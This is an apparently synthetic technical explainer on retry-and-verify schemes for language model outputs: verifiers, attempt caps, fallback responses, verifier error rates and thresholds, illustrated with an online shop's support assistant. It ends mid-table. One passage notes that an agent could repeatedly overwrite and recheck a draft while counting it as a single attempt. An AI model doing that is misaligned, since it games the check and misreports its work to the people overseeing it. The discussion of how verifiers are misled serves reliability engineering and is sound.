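# Retry-and-verify schemes for language model outputs: the verifier, the retry cap and the fallback response

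## How the generate, check and retry loop works

In a retry-and-verify scheme, a language model's draft reaches the user only after a separate checker accepts it. If the checker rejects the draft, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the user gets a prepared fallback response, such as a message that the system cannot answer.

The *generator* is the language model that writes the drafts. The *verifier* checks them and may be a trained classifier, a second language model, a test suite or a set of rules. The *attempt cap*, N, is the maximum number of drafts per request, including the first. The *fallback response* is what the user gets when the verifier accepts none of the drafts.

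One reason to use such a scheme is that language models are less predictable than ordinary software. In *Trust, but Verify*, a conference talk, Guardrails AI founder Rajpal (2023) compared a model with a database. A correct query for last month's spending always returns what the records hold, so other programs can build on the answer. A model may answer the same question differently on each call, and developers who rely on the prompt alone can control it only through English instructions. The loop enforces a check on the model's output before anything that depends on it can use it.

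### Why a second attempt can come out differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects the probabilities at later steps, so two answers that first differ at the fifth word can end with different conclusions.

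A setting called temperature controls how strongly the picks favour the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, yet the output often still varies between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can lead to quite different chains of reasoning.

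However, a retry loop should not rely on rounding noise to produce a better answer. It needs either real randomness in the sampling or something new in the prompt. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, says that asking again at temperature zero with the same input does not help. That is slightly too strict, because server load can change the output, but the practical advice is sound. Developers cannot always adjust the randomness. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), setting the temperature can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work, and Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On such models, developers have to work with the default sampling and the wording of the prompt.

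Variation between drafts is useful when the generator can answer the question but sometimes makes mistakes. If it gets a particular question right nine times in ten, a fresh draft after a bad one will probably be good. Variation helps much less when the question is too hard for the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Based on the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

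### One request, step by step

In pseudocode the whole loop is short:

```
for attempt = 1 to N:
    draft = generate(request, material)
    if verify(request, material, draft) == accept:
        return draft
return fallback_response
```

Here `material` is whatever the answer must be based on, such as a retrieved help article. The verifier also receives it, because it needs the article to check whether the draft is supported.

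The loop releases the first draft that passes and then stops. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) prints the instructions for a program-writing agent, under which leftover attempts are for repairing failures and "never an optimization budget". In each attempt, the agent generates once, saves once and runs the verifier once, then either records a success or moves on to the next attempt. Without such a rule, an agent could repeatedly overwrite and recheck a draft while counting all of it as one attempt.

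After a rejection, the simplest loop sends the same prompt again, but many loops add the reason for the failure. In Rajpal's example, a customer asks a help-centre chatbot how to change a password, and the model invents the location of the setting. The verifier finds that the help articles do not support that part of the answer. The next prompt contains the failed answer, the relevant articles and an explanation of what was unsupported. The revised answer has to pass the same checks as the first.

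The cap is easy to get wrong by one, because some developers count attempts and others count retries. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent with a "retry budget" of 1, which allows up to two attempts. An attempt cap of N allows up to N minus 1 retries.

When the attempts run out, the loop uses the fallback in the last line of the pseudocode. The agent in *Names Can Hurt* switches to another model with its own retry budget. *LATTS* (2025), which runs this kind of loop on each reasoning step, can stop and return "I don't know". Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a chapter of a programming course, advises choosing the fallback in advance, because behaviour improvised after a failure tends to be inconsistent and hard to explain.

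The Aalto chapter also distinguishes three kinds of failure. A request may fail on the network, the provider may return a malformed response, or the model may give a well-formed answer that is no good. Only the last is a rejected draft. A timeout doesn't indicate how good the generator's answers are, so the code inside `generate` should handle it separately, with its own retry limit. If timeouts use up the attempt cap, users get the fallback response to questions the model could have answered.

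A system can also have every part of the loop and still let bad drafts through. The Guardrails software that Rajpal presented lets a developer choose what happens when a check fails. One option is to only log the failure and carry on, which may be useful for trying out a new check.

### Best-of-N, majority voting and training on verified outputs

Several other methods also generate many drafts and keep some of them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish ranking from verification. Ranking picks the best of several candidates, while verification accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. They add that some papers also call rankers verifiers.

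Best-of-N is the main ranking method. As *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) defines it, a verifier gives every draft a numerical score and the system submits the draft with the highest score. Best-of-N generates all N drafts for every request, whereas the retry loop generates a second draft only if the first fails. Best-of-N also has no step for rejecting every draft, so the system submits the highest-scoring one even if all N are bad.

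Extra drafts also have different effects in the two methods. In best-of-N, they push the selected answer towards the top of the score range, where Iyengar shows that answers may be more or less accurate than the average accepted answer. In an accept-or-reject loop, extra drafts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the accuracy of what passes for a given question and a fixed generator and verifier. Iyengar derives this for a system that draws N drafts and submits a random accepted one. The result also holds for the loop, because the first accepted draft is as likely to be correct as a random accepted one.

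Majority voting needs no separate verifier. The system samples many answers and submits the most common one. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) also lists this method as self-consistency. It suits questions with short answers that software can compare, such as numbers, and is hard to apply to a paragraph of advice. It can also select a wrong answer because that answer is the most common. In Iyengar's data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, voting stays near 43% accuracy even when the samples include a right answer for 98% of the problems.

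Developers also use verifiers to build training data. The model generates many solutions, the verifier removes the ones that fail, and the rest become training examples for a model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that an imperfect verifier puts mislabelled examples into the training set. A retry loop doesn't train the generator, so a bad draft that the verifier accepts affects only one user's answer.

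### Two engineering ancestors

Data links have long used automatic repeat request, in which the receiver checks each block of data for errors and the sender retransmits any lost or damaged block. Fairhurst and Wood (2002), in *Advice to link designers on link Automatic Repeat reQuest (ARQ)*, use the term *persistence* for how long a link keeps retrying, and warn that a link with no retry limit has no clear upper bound on delay. The software counterpart is the recovery block, which Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, date to their group's 1975 paper. A program runs its primary routine and applies an acceptance test; if the test fails, it restores the earlier state and runs an alternate routine. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, calculated that if faults are rare and independent, adding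 routines beyond the second hardly changes the chance of an undetected error. That chance depends mainly on how many errors the acceptance test misses. A language model loop is closer to the recovery block than to the data link, because the model has no correct original to resend.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

The term "false positive" has two opposite senses in writing about verifiers. Stroebl and colleagues and Iyengar use it for a wrong solution that passes the verifier, because their verifiers test for correctness and "positive" means "passed". A safety classifier tests for harm, so "positive" means "flagged" and a false positive is a harmless item that gets blocked. When Anthropic announced on September 24, 2026 that it would resume charging for some refused requests, it described the categories concerned as ones with "low volumes of false positives", meaning mistaken refusals.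 A low rate of one kind of false positive is not evidence of a low rate of the other.

A *wrong acceptance* happens when the verifier passes a bad draft, and a *wrong rejection* happens when it rejects a good one.

### A support assistant as a running example

Suppose an online shop's assistant answers customers' questions from the shop's policy document, and a customer asks whether they can return opened headphones after three weeks. A right answer here is *context-correct*, meaning that the policy document supports it, it addresses the question, and it follows the shop's rules for the assistant.

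The assistant's generator drafts a right answer 90% of the time. The verifier accepts 95% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. These are round figures for illustration, and multiplying them gives four possible outcomes for one attempt:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right draft | 85.5% | 4.5% | 90% |
| Wrong draft | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10% |
| Total | 86.5% | 13.5% | 100% |

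Correct drafts that the verifier accepts make up 85.5% of all drafts (0.90 × 0.95), and wrong drafts that it accepts make up 1.0% (0.10 × 0.10). The sum, 86.5%, is the *pass rate*, s, which is the probability that the verifier accepts a draft, rightly or wrongly. The share of released answers that are wrong, the *released error share*, is therefore 1.0 / 86.5, or about 1.2%.

The wrong acceptances are also the hardest outcome to notice, because in the shop's records the 1.0% wrongly accepted look just like the 85.5% correctly accepted. Melliar-Smith observed that a log of failures will reveal an acceptance test that rejects good results, but that a test that accepts bad ones is harder to catch.

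A designer has to trade off wrong answers released, requests that end in the fallback response, and cost or delay. With no verifier, 1,000 customers all get an answer, and 100 of the answers are wrong. With the verifier and a cap of one attempt, the wrong answers fall to 10, but 135 customers get the fallback response, 45 of them because the verifier rejected a correct draft. Raising the cap to two adds 135 drafts and 135 checks. If the second attempts go as well as the first, the *fallback rate* drops from 13.5% to about 1.8%, or 18 customers. The number of wrong answers rises from 10 to about 11, because more customers get an answer and the same 1.2% of answers are wrong. A stricter verifier would lower that share but reject more drafts, which would lead to more retries and fallbacks.

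Most of the shop's customers wait for one draft and one check, but those who reach the cap wait for all N drafts and checks and then get the fallback. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured how much extra attempts helped a programming model, Coder-7B, with up to 50 attempts per problem. Four attempts gave 83% of the improvement that fifty gave and took 1.35 times as long as a single attempt. Eight gave 93% and took 1.73 times as long as a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the fallback rate fell from 77.8% with one attempt to 38.9% with fifty.

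## Defining a correct response and building the verifier

A draft can be wrong in several unrelated ways, so a developer has to break "context-correct" into separate questions before building a verifier. For the shop's assistant, the developer needs to ask whether a draft is supported, whether it is relevant, and whether it follows the shop's rules.

### Three questions about one draft

Suppose the policy lets customers return unopened items within 30 days of delivery and opened items within 14 days, and adds that a two-year guarantee covers faults. One of the shop's rules forbids the assistant to ask for payment details. The customer wants to return opened headphones after three weeks. Here are a good draft and three bad ones:

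| Draft | Supported? | Answers the question? | Keeps the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. You can return opened items only within 14 days, so three weeks is too late. If the headphones are faulty, the two-year guarantee covers them." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes. You can return headphones within 30 days." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You can return unopened items within 30 days." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "No. The limit for opened items is 14 days. Send me your card number so I can find the order." | Yes | Yes | No |

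The error in the draft that promises 30 days is easy to miss because that figure does appear in the policy. The draft about unopened items would pass even a perfect check of whether the policy supports it, so only a relevance check can catch it.

A statement can be true without being supported by the source text. In an example that Google DeepMind (2024) published from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, the instructions require the model to rely solely on the supplied text. Under such a rule, a true sentence about consumer law fails if the shop's policy doesn't mention it. The shop loses some useful answers, but the verifier can check each answer against the policy alone.

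Some drafts are neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. "You have 14 days to return opened items" is supported, but it leaves the customer to work out that three weeks is too long. The developer should write down how to label such cases before anyone labels examples. Otherwise two people may label the same draft differently, and a verifier trained on their labels will learn from contradictory examples.

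### What each kind of verifier can certify

| Verifier | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the formal statement's definitions and axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Schema validation | The output has the required fields and types | Whether the values are right |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
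| Classifier trained on labelled drafts | The draft resembles drafts that people labelled good | Drafts unlike the training data |
| Support model | The model finds the claim supported by the supplied text | Relevance, the rules, and errors in the text itself |
| Prompted language model | The model judges the draft good under its instructions | Any mistake the model shares with the generator |

Exact checkers apply fixed rules and give the same result every time. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, is among the strictest, but it cannot process every mathematical proof (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*).

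Schema validation is a common way to verify a response. Gishamer and Arwadi, in *Practical Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of GenAI Systems in Customer Operations*, describe how their company, Open Systems, extracts maintenance dates from internet providers' emails. One check calls the model again until its output is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and another does so until the output contains the expected fields. Both have a retry limit, after which the system returns an empty response.

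Neither check shows that a date is right, so the company added a rule for dates with an unclear format. The software picks the earliest reading that falls after the email's date. If an email of 1 June mentions "07.06", the rule gives 7 June. This guess is sensible but wrong if the provider meant 6 July and was giving five weeks' notice.

A trained classifier suits questions that depend on an organisation's own habits. Open Systems sorts support tickets into three queues, and its "Routine" queue holds the very complex ones, which an outsider would not guess. Gishamer and Arwadi fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on tickets that staff had already sorted. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 score of 0.83 (a combined measure of precision and recall), against 0.52 for a prompted large model. It sorted tickets rather than checking drafts, but checking drafts against an organisation's own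 rules presents the same difficulty.

A support model is a classifier that predicts whether a given text supports a given claim. Because the text is part of the input, one model can serve many applications. A prompted language model can handle all three of the shop's questions without any training data, so it is the quickest verifier to build.

### Data, labels and inputs for a trained verifier

A support classifier learns from examples that each contain a document, a claim and a label. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) started from 30,400 human-labelled examples in the development set of LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for support checking. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning and a yes-or-no label for each. They discarded the roughly 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the remaining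 24,100. The fine-tuned model takes a document and a claim, writes a short rationale and gives a verdict. It gives the same label to claims the document contradicts and claims it never mentions, which is enough for an accept-or-reject decision.

The model's balanced accuracy on the benchmark was 78.1% when it was trained to give its reasoning with the verdict, and 57.5% when it was trained to give only the verdict. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing scores 50%.) The filtering probably removed some examples with wrong labels, but it probably also removed some that were just hard, which a verifier needs in its training. Rao and colleagues did not measure the effect of losing those hard examples.

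The 78.1% also comes from a model trained on the benchmark's own development set. The same model scored 64.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 52.2% on claims that require arithmetic, which is hardly better than guessing. Checking the good draft about the headphones takes a little arithmetic, since the verifier has to work out that three weeks is more than 14 days. A common error on the main benchmark was accepting a claim because it reused the document's wording, as the 30-day draft does.

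Developers who lack labelled examples can make them. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) wanted a verifier that checks each sentence as the generator finishes it, partly because errors spread. In nearly half of the wrong answers on one of their two question-answering datasets, every sentence from the first error onwards was false. They found no suitable dataset with labels for individual sentences, so they had GPT-4o make true examples by rephrasing sentences from reference answers and false ones by turning such sentences into a "plausible lie".

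Each training example was an answer cut off at the end of a sentence, with a marker before its last sentence. Only that last sentence could be false, so the model learned to judge the newest sentence given correct earlier ones. Two fine-tuned models, with seven and eight billion parameters, reached test accuracies between 81.7% and 93.0%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

These scores are probably too high. Without sentence-level labels, the test sentences presumably came from the same process, and a false statement that GPT-4o inserts on request may be easier to spot than a mistake the generator makes by itself. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also mislabel sentences. In their formulas, the verifier receives only the answer so far, while any retrieved passages go to the model that rewrites bad sentences, so the verifier judges whether a sentence looks true.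 The shop's verifier must also receive the policy and the customer's question.

Human labels contain errors too. *DeepFact*, a 2026 study of fact-checking for long research reports, found that experts were more reliable when they audited existing labels than when they labelled once from scratch. It reported expert accuracy of 90.9% after three extra rounds of auditing. A reasonable plan for the shop is to collect drafts that its own generator wrote for real questions, have staff label each draft separately for support, relevance and compliance with the rules, and have someone review every label where staff and an early version of the verifier disagree.

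### Checking citations with a smaller model

An early design, *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), checks answers to questions that need cited sources without training a verifier. A large model reads five passages and writes an answer with citations. A smaller model then gets the same question and only the cited passages, and writes its own answer. If the two answers are similar enough, the system releases the large model's answer. If not, it keeps the parts they agree on, fetches more passages and tries again, up to four times. After the last attempt it releases whatever the large model wrote, so it has no real fallback response.

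If the citations are good, even a weak model should be able to reach the answer from the cited passages alone. Small models also know less, so they depend more on the passages and are more easily misled by an irrelevant citation. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with many answers, the average of the correctness and citation scores rose from 24.6 to 27.5 with a 13-billion-parameter verifier and to 26.4 with a 70-billion-parameter version. When the 13-billion model could read everything the large model had read, the score fell to 25.6, so much of the gain came from restricting the input. The evidence for using a separate small model is weaker, because the large model reached 27.2 when it checked itself in the same way.

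CaLM's agreement test would be risky for the shop. It measures the share of adjacent word pairs that the two answers have in common, with a threshold of at most 0.5. "You can return opened headphones within 14 days" and the same sentence with "30 days" share five of their seven word pairs, or 0.71, so they would count as agreeing. Hsu and colleagues also concede that both models can invent the same thing.

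### How accurate support checkers are now

LLM-AggreFact is now the usual benchmark for support models. It combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled against source documents, including RAGTruth, which *HalluGuard* (2025) singles out as relevant to systems that answer from retrieved text. In that study, from October 2025, the open model Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 77.6%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) puts the best published average at about 79.5% by mid-November 2026. It reports 79.51% for the authors' own system, which asks up to three models questions about each part of a claim, and 79.45% for the best single model. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they say that a gap this small means nothing.

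An average score doesn't show whether a checker more often rejects supported claims or accepts unsupported ones. One of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepted 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones. The combined system was stricter, accepting 82% and catching 77%. Results also vary widely with the material. On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions, the leading systems all score about 60%, while on RAGTruth the combined system accepted 85% of supported claims and caught 91% of unsupported ones.

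The running example is therefore optimistic in assuming that the verifier accepts 95% of right drafts and catches 90% of wrong ones. If the shop's verifier matched the RAGTruth figures, about 1.2% of released answers would still be wrong, but the verifier would reject 23% of drafts instead of 13.5%. With the system's average figures, it would reject 24% of drafts, and about 3% of released answers would be wrong.

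Longer answers make a verifier more likely to reject a good draft if it checks each claim separately. The good draft about the headphones contains three claims. If the verifier accepts each supported claim 82% of the time and errs independently on each, it will pass the whole draft only 55% of the time. Checking the draft as a whole avoids this problem but misses more errors. Hobbs and Hinson tested their system on news summaries of several sentences, where typically one detail is wrong. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while a single model reading each summary whole caught 21. Much of the difference came from reading one sentence at a time.

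Better generators still need a verifier. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported content to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries.

### Why the verifier should fail differently from the generator

The figure that matters in a retry loop is how often the verifier accepts the generator's wrong drafts. Benchmark accuracy measures the verifier's errors on other models' text, so a verifier can score well on a benchmark and still accept many of these drafts if it makes the same mistakes as the generator.

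*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models accept their own wrong answers and those of other models. Six models that answer questions about medical images each judged wrong answers from all six without being told who wrote them. On average, a model accepted 71% of its own wrong answers. After the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when that model had written it.

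The shop's verifier accepts 10% of wrong drafts. Those ratios would raise that rate to between 20% and 49%, and the share of released responses that are wrong from 1.2% to between 2.3% and 5.4%. Medical images are a hard case and the shop's text may be easier, so these figures only illustrate how much a shared weakness can matter.

Hiding the first answer from the verifier does not reliably prevent it from repeating the same error. When Jin and colleagues had models solve the question again without seeing the first answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A narrower check worked somewhat better. The model named one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, looked for that detail without knowing which answer it favoured, and then decided. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but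 also overturned 12% of the right ones.

Using a verifier from a different model family also helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. It defines *verifier gain* as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which for the shop is 98.8% minus 90%, or 8.8 percentage points. Gains were largest when the verifier came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself. As models got better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family. Lu and colleagues also ran actual retry loops of up to ten attempts with 144 generator-verifier pairs, and the measured gains followed the predicted ones.

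Using a verifier from a different model family than the generator does not guarantee that it will catch the generator's errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) likewise found that weaker generators make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that verifiers catch these more easily. Upgrading the generator should therefore reduce the number of wrong drafts but increase the share of them that the verifier misses.

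### The Verification Trap study

Even two unrelated models can make the same mistake if their instructions contain it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Trap* by inserting one false sentence into each programming problem. In two of the three benchmarks, the sentence stated that the input list was already sorted, and in the third, that inputs would be small. They did not change the hidden tests that decided correctness. In a control condition, they inserted a harmless sentence instead.

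A generator wrote 64 programs for each problem. A verifier, given the same altered problem, wrote unit tests, and the system chose the program that passed the largest share of them. This is best-of-N selection, but the verifier's tests would cause the same errors in an accept-or-reject loop.

The false sentence lowered the share of problems with a correct final choice in all 11 combinations of benchmark and model, by 8.4 percentage points overall and by 13.8 in the worst case. Part of the drop came from worse programs, but the system also more often chose a wrong program when a right one was among the 64. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this happened on 4.7% of problems in the HumanEval+ benchmark with the original text and on 12.0% with the false sentence. Across all combinations, the rate rose by 4.3 points. This increase was statistically clear in the pooled data, but in only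 four of the individual combinations.

The verifiers wrote fewer of the tests that would have exposed the error. Of the 32-billion-parameter model's list tests, 41% used an unsorted list with the original problems, 22% with the false sentence added, and 42% with the harmless sentence added. He and colleagues then kept the same programs and removed the false sentence from only the verifier's prompt. The system missed available correct answers less often, by 2.9 to 7.9 percentage points depending on the verifier.

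More of the same checking hardly helped. These are results for the 7-billion model on HumanEval+, with the false sentence in place:

| Change | Correct final choices |
|---|---|
| None | 77.0% |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.0% |
| More programs to choose from | 76.7% |
| New programs written under a warning against assumptions | 77.7% |
| Preferring those new programs when test scores are close | 81.1% |
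| A separate "robustness auditor" | 81.8% |
| Audits from several angles | 82.4% |

The auditor is a prompted model that reads the original problem and one program, then rates how much the program relies on assumptions the task does not justify. The last three changes apply only to problems that a simple statistical model flags as risky from the pattern of test results. An auditor that saw the false sentence kept most of the benefit, at 80.4%, so asking a different question mattered more than removing that sentence from the prompt. The percentages imply about 150 problems, so the best remedy fixed roughly eight, and the ranking of the three successful remedies is not reliable.

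A fair objection to the design is that some of the "wrong" programs correctly followed a bad specification, since the altered problem only required a program that works on sorted lists. But one program chosen in the study fails even on some sorted lists. It assumed that every number after the first even one was also even, which is false for a list such as 2, 3.

In the shop, the false sentence would usually come from a customer who writes, "Since you take back opened items for 30 days, how do I send these in?" The generator may write a reply that assumes this is true, and a verifier that checks only whether the reply fits the question may pass it. One defence is to give the support check the policy and the draft without the customer's message. If the policy document is out of date, both models will be wrong, and only correcting the document will help.

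### Combining several weak verifiers

Developers often have several mediocre verifiers and few labelled examples for testing them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gathered 33 verifiers, some prompted language models and others reward models, which are trained to score answers. Weighting the verifiers by accuracy beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points, but learning the weights required a large set of labelled answers. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

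Their method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Let p be the share of right drafts, *a* the probability that a verifier accepts a right draft and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If two verifiers err independently, then

P(both accept) = p × a₁ × a₂ + (1 − p) × b₁ × b₂

Two verifiers like the shop's would both accept 81.3% of drafts. If their verdicts were unrelated to correctness, they would both accept only 74.8% (0.865 × 0.865). The extra agreement shows that both verifiers' verdicts are related to correctness. Weaver needs a handful of labelled examples to estimate p. With three verifiers, the individual and joint acceptance rates then give six equations for the six unknown values of *a* and *b*, which are enough to determine those values if the verifiers are better than chance.

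With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, choosing answers by combined verifier scores improved accuracy by 14.5% over taking the first draft. Running dozens of large verifiers on every draft takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one model of 400 million parameters to reproduce the combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

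The weak point is the assumption that the verifiers make errors independently. If two verifiers wrongly accept the same drafts, the equations treat that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Three prompted models that all misread the returns policy in the same way would get high weights.

### Exact checks or model judgements

Exact checks take little compute and are repeatable, and a developer can trace every rejection to a rule and correct it. A customer's false premise also does not affect their results. But they can test few of the properties that matter. For example, a schema cannot detect that a sentence about unopened items fails to answer a question about opened ones. Model-based checks can detect this, at the error rates given above.

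A consistent rule can still be a poor test. One rule in GauntletScore compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. On the benchmark, it rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. In the shop, a simple rule of this kind would reject "two weeks" where the policy has "14 days". Running a check in software also doesn't make it independent. In the Verification Trap study, the computer executed every unit test exactly, but a misled model had written the tests.

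It makes sense to use exact checks wherever the question is exact. The shop can require the generator to return both its answer and the policy sentence it relied on. Ordinary code can then confirm that this sentence appears word for word in the policy and that the reply doesn't ask for a card number in any of the usual phrasings. A model should judge whether the quoted sentence supports the answer and whether the answer addresses the customer's question, preferably a model from a different family than the generator and tested on the generator's real mistakes.

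## Measuring the verifier's errors and setting its threshold

To judge a verifier, a developer needs to know t, the share of right drafts it accepts, and f, the share of wrong drafts it accepts. The running example uses assumed values of 95% for t and 10% for f, but in practice a developer has to estimate both from labelled drafts.

### Counting errors in a labelled sample

Suppose the shop saves 1,000 first drafts that its generator wrote for real customers. Staff mark each draft right or wrong without seeing the verifier's verdict, which might sway them. The shop then runs the verifier on all 1,000. If the verifier accepts 855 of the 900 right drafts, t is 95%. If it accepts 10 of the 100 wrong drafts, f is 10%.

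The estimate of f is much less certain than the estimate of t, because it rests on only 100 drafts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 93.4% to 96.2% for t and from 5.5% to 17.4% for f. A better generator would make f harder to estimate. If 99% of drafts were right, staff who labeled 1,000 drafts would find only about ten wrong ones.

Labeling only the drafts that the verifier accepted would be cheaper. It would show how many released answers are wrong, but not how many right drafts the verifier blocked or what a looser threshold would let through. The shop can also reuse labels on unfiltered drafts to test a new verifier, as long as the generator stays the same.

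Labelling mistakes can distort f badly. Suppose staff mark 1% of the right drafts as wrong. That adds nine drafts to the "wrong" pile, and the verifier accepts eight or nine of them because they are right. The shop would then estimate f at 17% instead of 10%. Something similar happened with MBPP, a set of programming problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in model training, reports that MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that stricter tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of that 15.3% were actually wrong. The shop can check f for such mistakes by reviewing only the drafts that staff marked wrong and the verifier accepted, about 19 in this example.

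### From error rates to the released error share

Let p be the chance that a draft is right. A share p of all drafts is right and the verifier accepts a fraction t of those, so right drafts that pass make up pt of the total. Wrong drafts that pass make up (1 − p)f. Together they give the pass rate:

s = pt + (1 − p)f

Dividing the wrong drafts that pass by the pass rate gives the released error share:

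released error share = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For the shop, this gives 1.16%, which rounds to the 1.2% found earlier. Almost all of the uncertainty in f carries over to this figure, so the interval from 5.5% to 17.4% for f gives a released error share between 0.6% and 2.0%.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same result using odds, which makes the calculation easier to do mentally. Before the check, the odds that a draft is right are p to 1 − p, or 9 to 1 for the shop. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, here 9.5, so an accepted draft has odds of 85.5 to 1. If t and f are equal, the multiplier is 1, and accepted drafts are no more likely to be right than unchecked ones, however many drafts the check rejects.

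Halving f to 5% would cut the released error share to 0.58%, while raising t to 100% would cut it only to 1.10%. Raising t would, however, save 45 correct drafts in every 1,000 from rejection.

The generator's own accuracy matters just as much. With t and f unchanged, the results would be:

| Right drafts (p) | Pass rate | Released error share |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.2% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1.16% |
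| 50% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 29.6% |

A team that measures only averages could miss that a very high proportion of its released answers to the hardest questions are wrong, even if the proportion is low overall. If it has enough labeled examples, it should measure error rates separately for each kind of question.

### Why drafts from another source mislead

Taking t and f from a benchmark or from tests with an older generator would save labelling work, but the figures can be far off. In *Variation in Verification*, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger generator. That means f rose from 32% to 83%. With the shop's own t and p, those values of f would give released error shares of 3.6% and 8.8%, compared with 10% without a verifier.

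Unit tests show the same pattern. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The tests were the same for every model, but the better models more often made errors that the tests didn't cover.

If a larger generator's wrong answers pass a verifier more often, and the verifier gives a score, resetting the threshold may solve the problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong maths answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. So a developer who upgrades the generator should label new drafts and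 use them to reset the threshold. A test suite has no threshold, so it needs new tests instead.

The mix of questions also affects t. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one study, verifiers rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. Testing the shop's verifier on simple questions about opening hours would overstate how well it handles disputes about returns.

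The shop also has to test the exact verifier it will run. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that gave four configurations of common maths checkers correct answers in a different notation. One configuration accepted 53.8% of them and another 95.2%. For a prompted verifier, the equivalent of a configuration is the model version and the prompt wording, so the shop should measure the errors again if either changes.

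An ordinary sample may miss some kinds of rare but dangerous drafts. Gupta and Joshi describe prompted judges that approved answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B approved such answers 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. A generator that occasionally returns an empty or cut-off reply could trigger the same error. The shop can write a few dozen such drafts by hand and check that the verifier rejects them, but it should leave them out of its estimate of f, which they would distort.

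### What a stricter threshold changes

Many verifiers produce a score, and the developer decides how high a draft must score to pass. A higher bar lowers both t and f. Suppose the shop tightens its threshold until the verifier accepts 70% of right drafts and 0.6% of wrong ones:

| | No verifier | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted (t) | 100% | 95% | 70% |
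| Wrong drafts accepted (f) | 100% | 10% | 0.6% |
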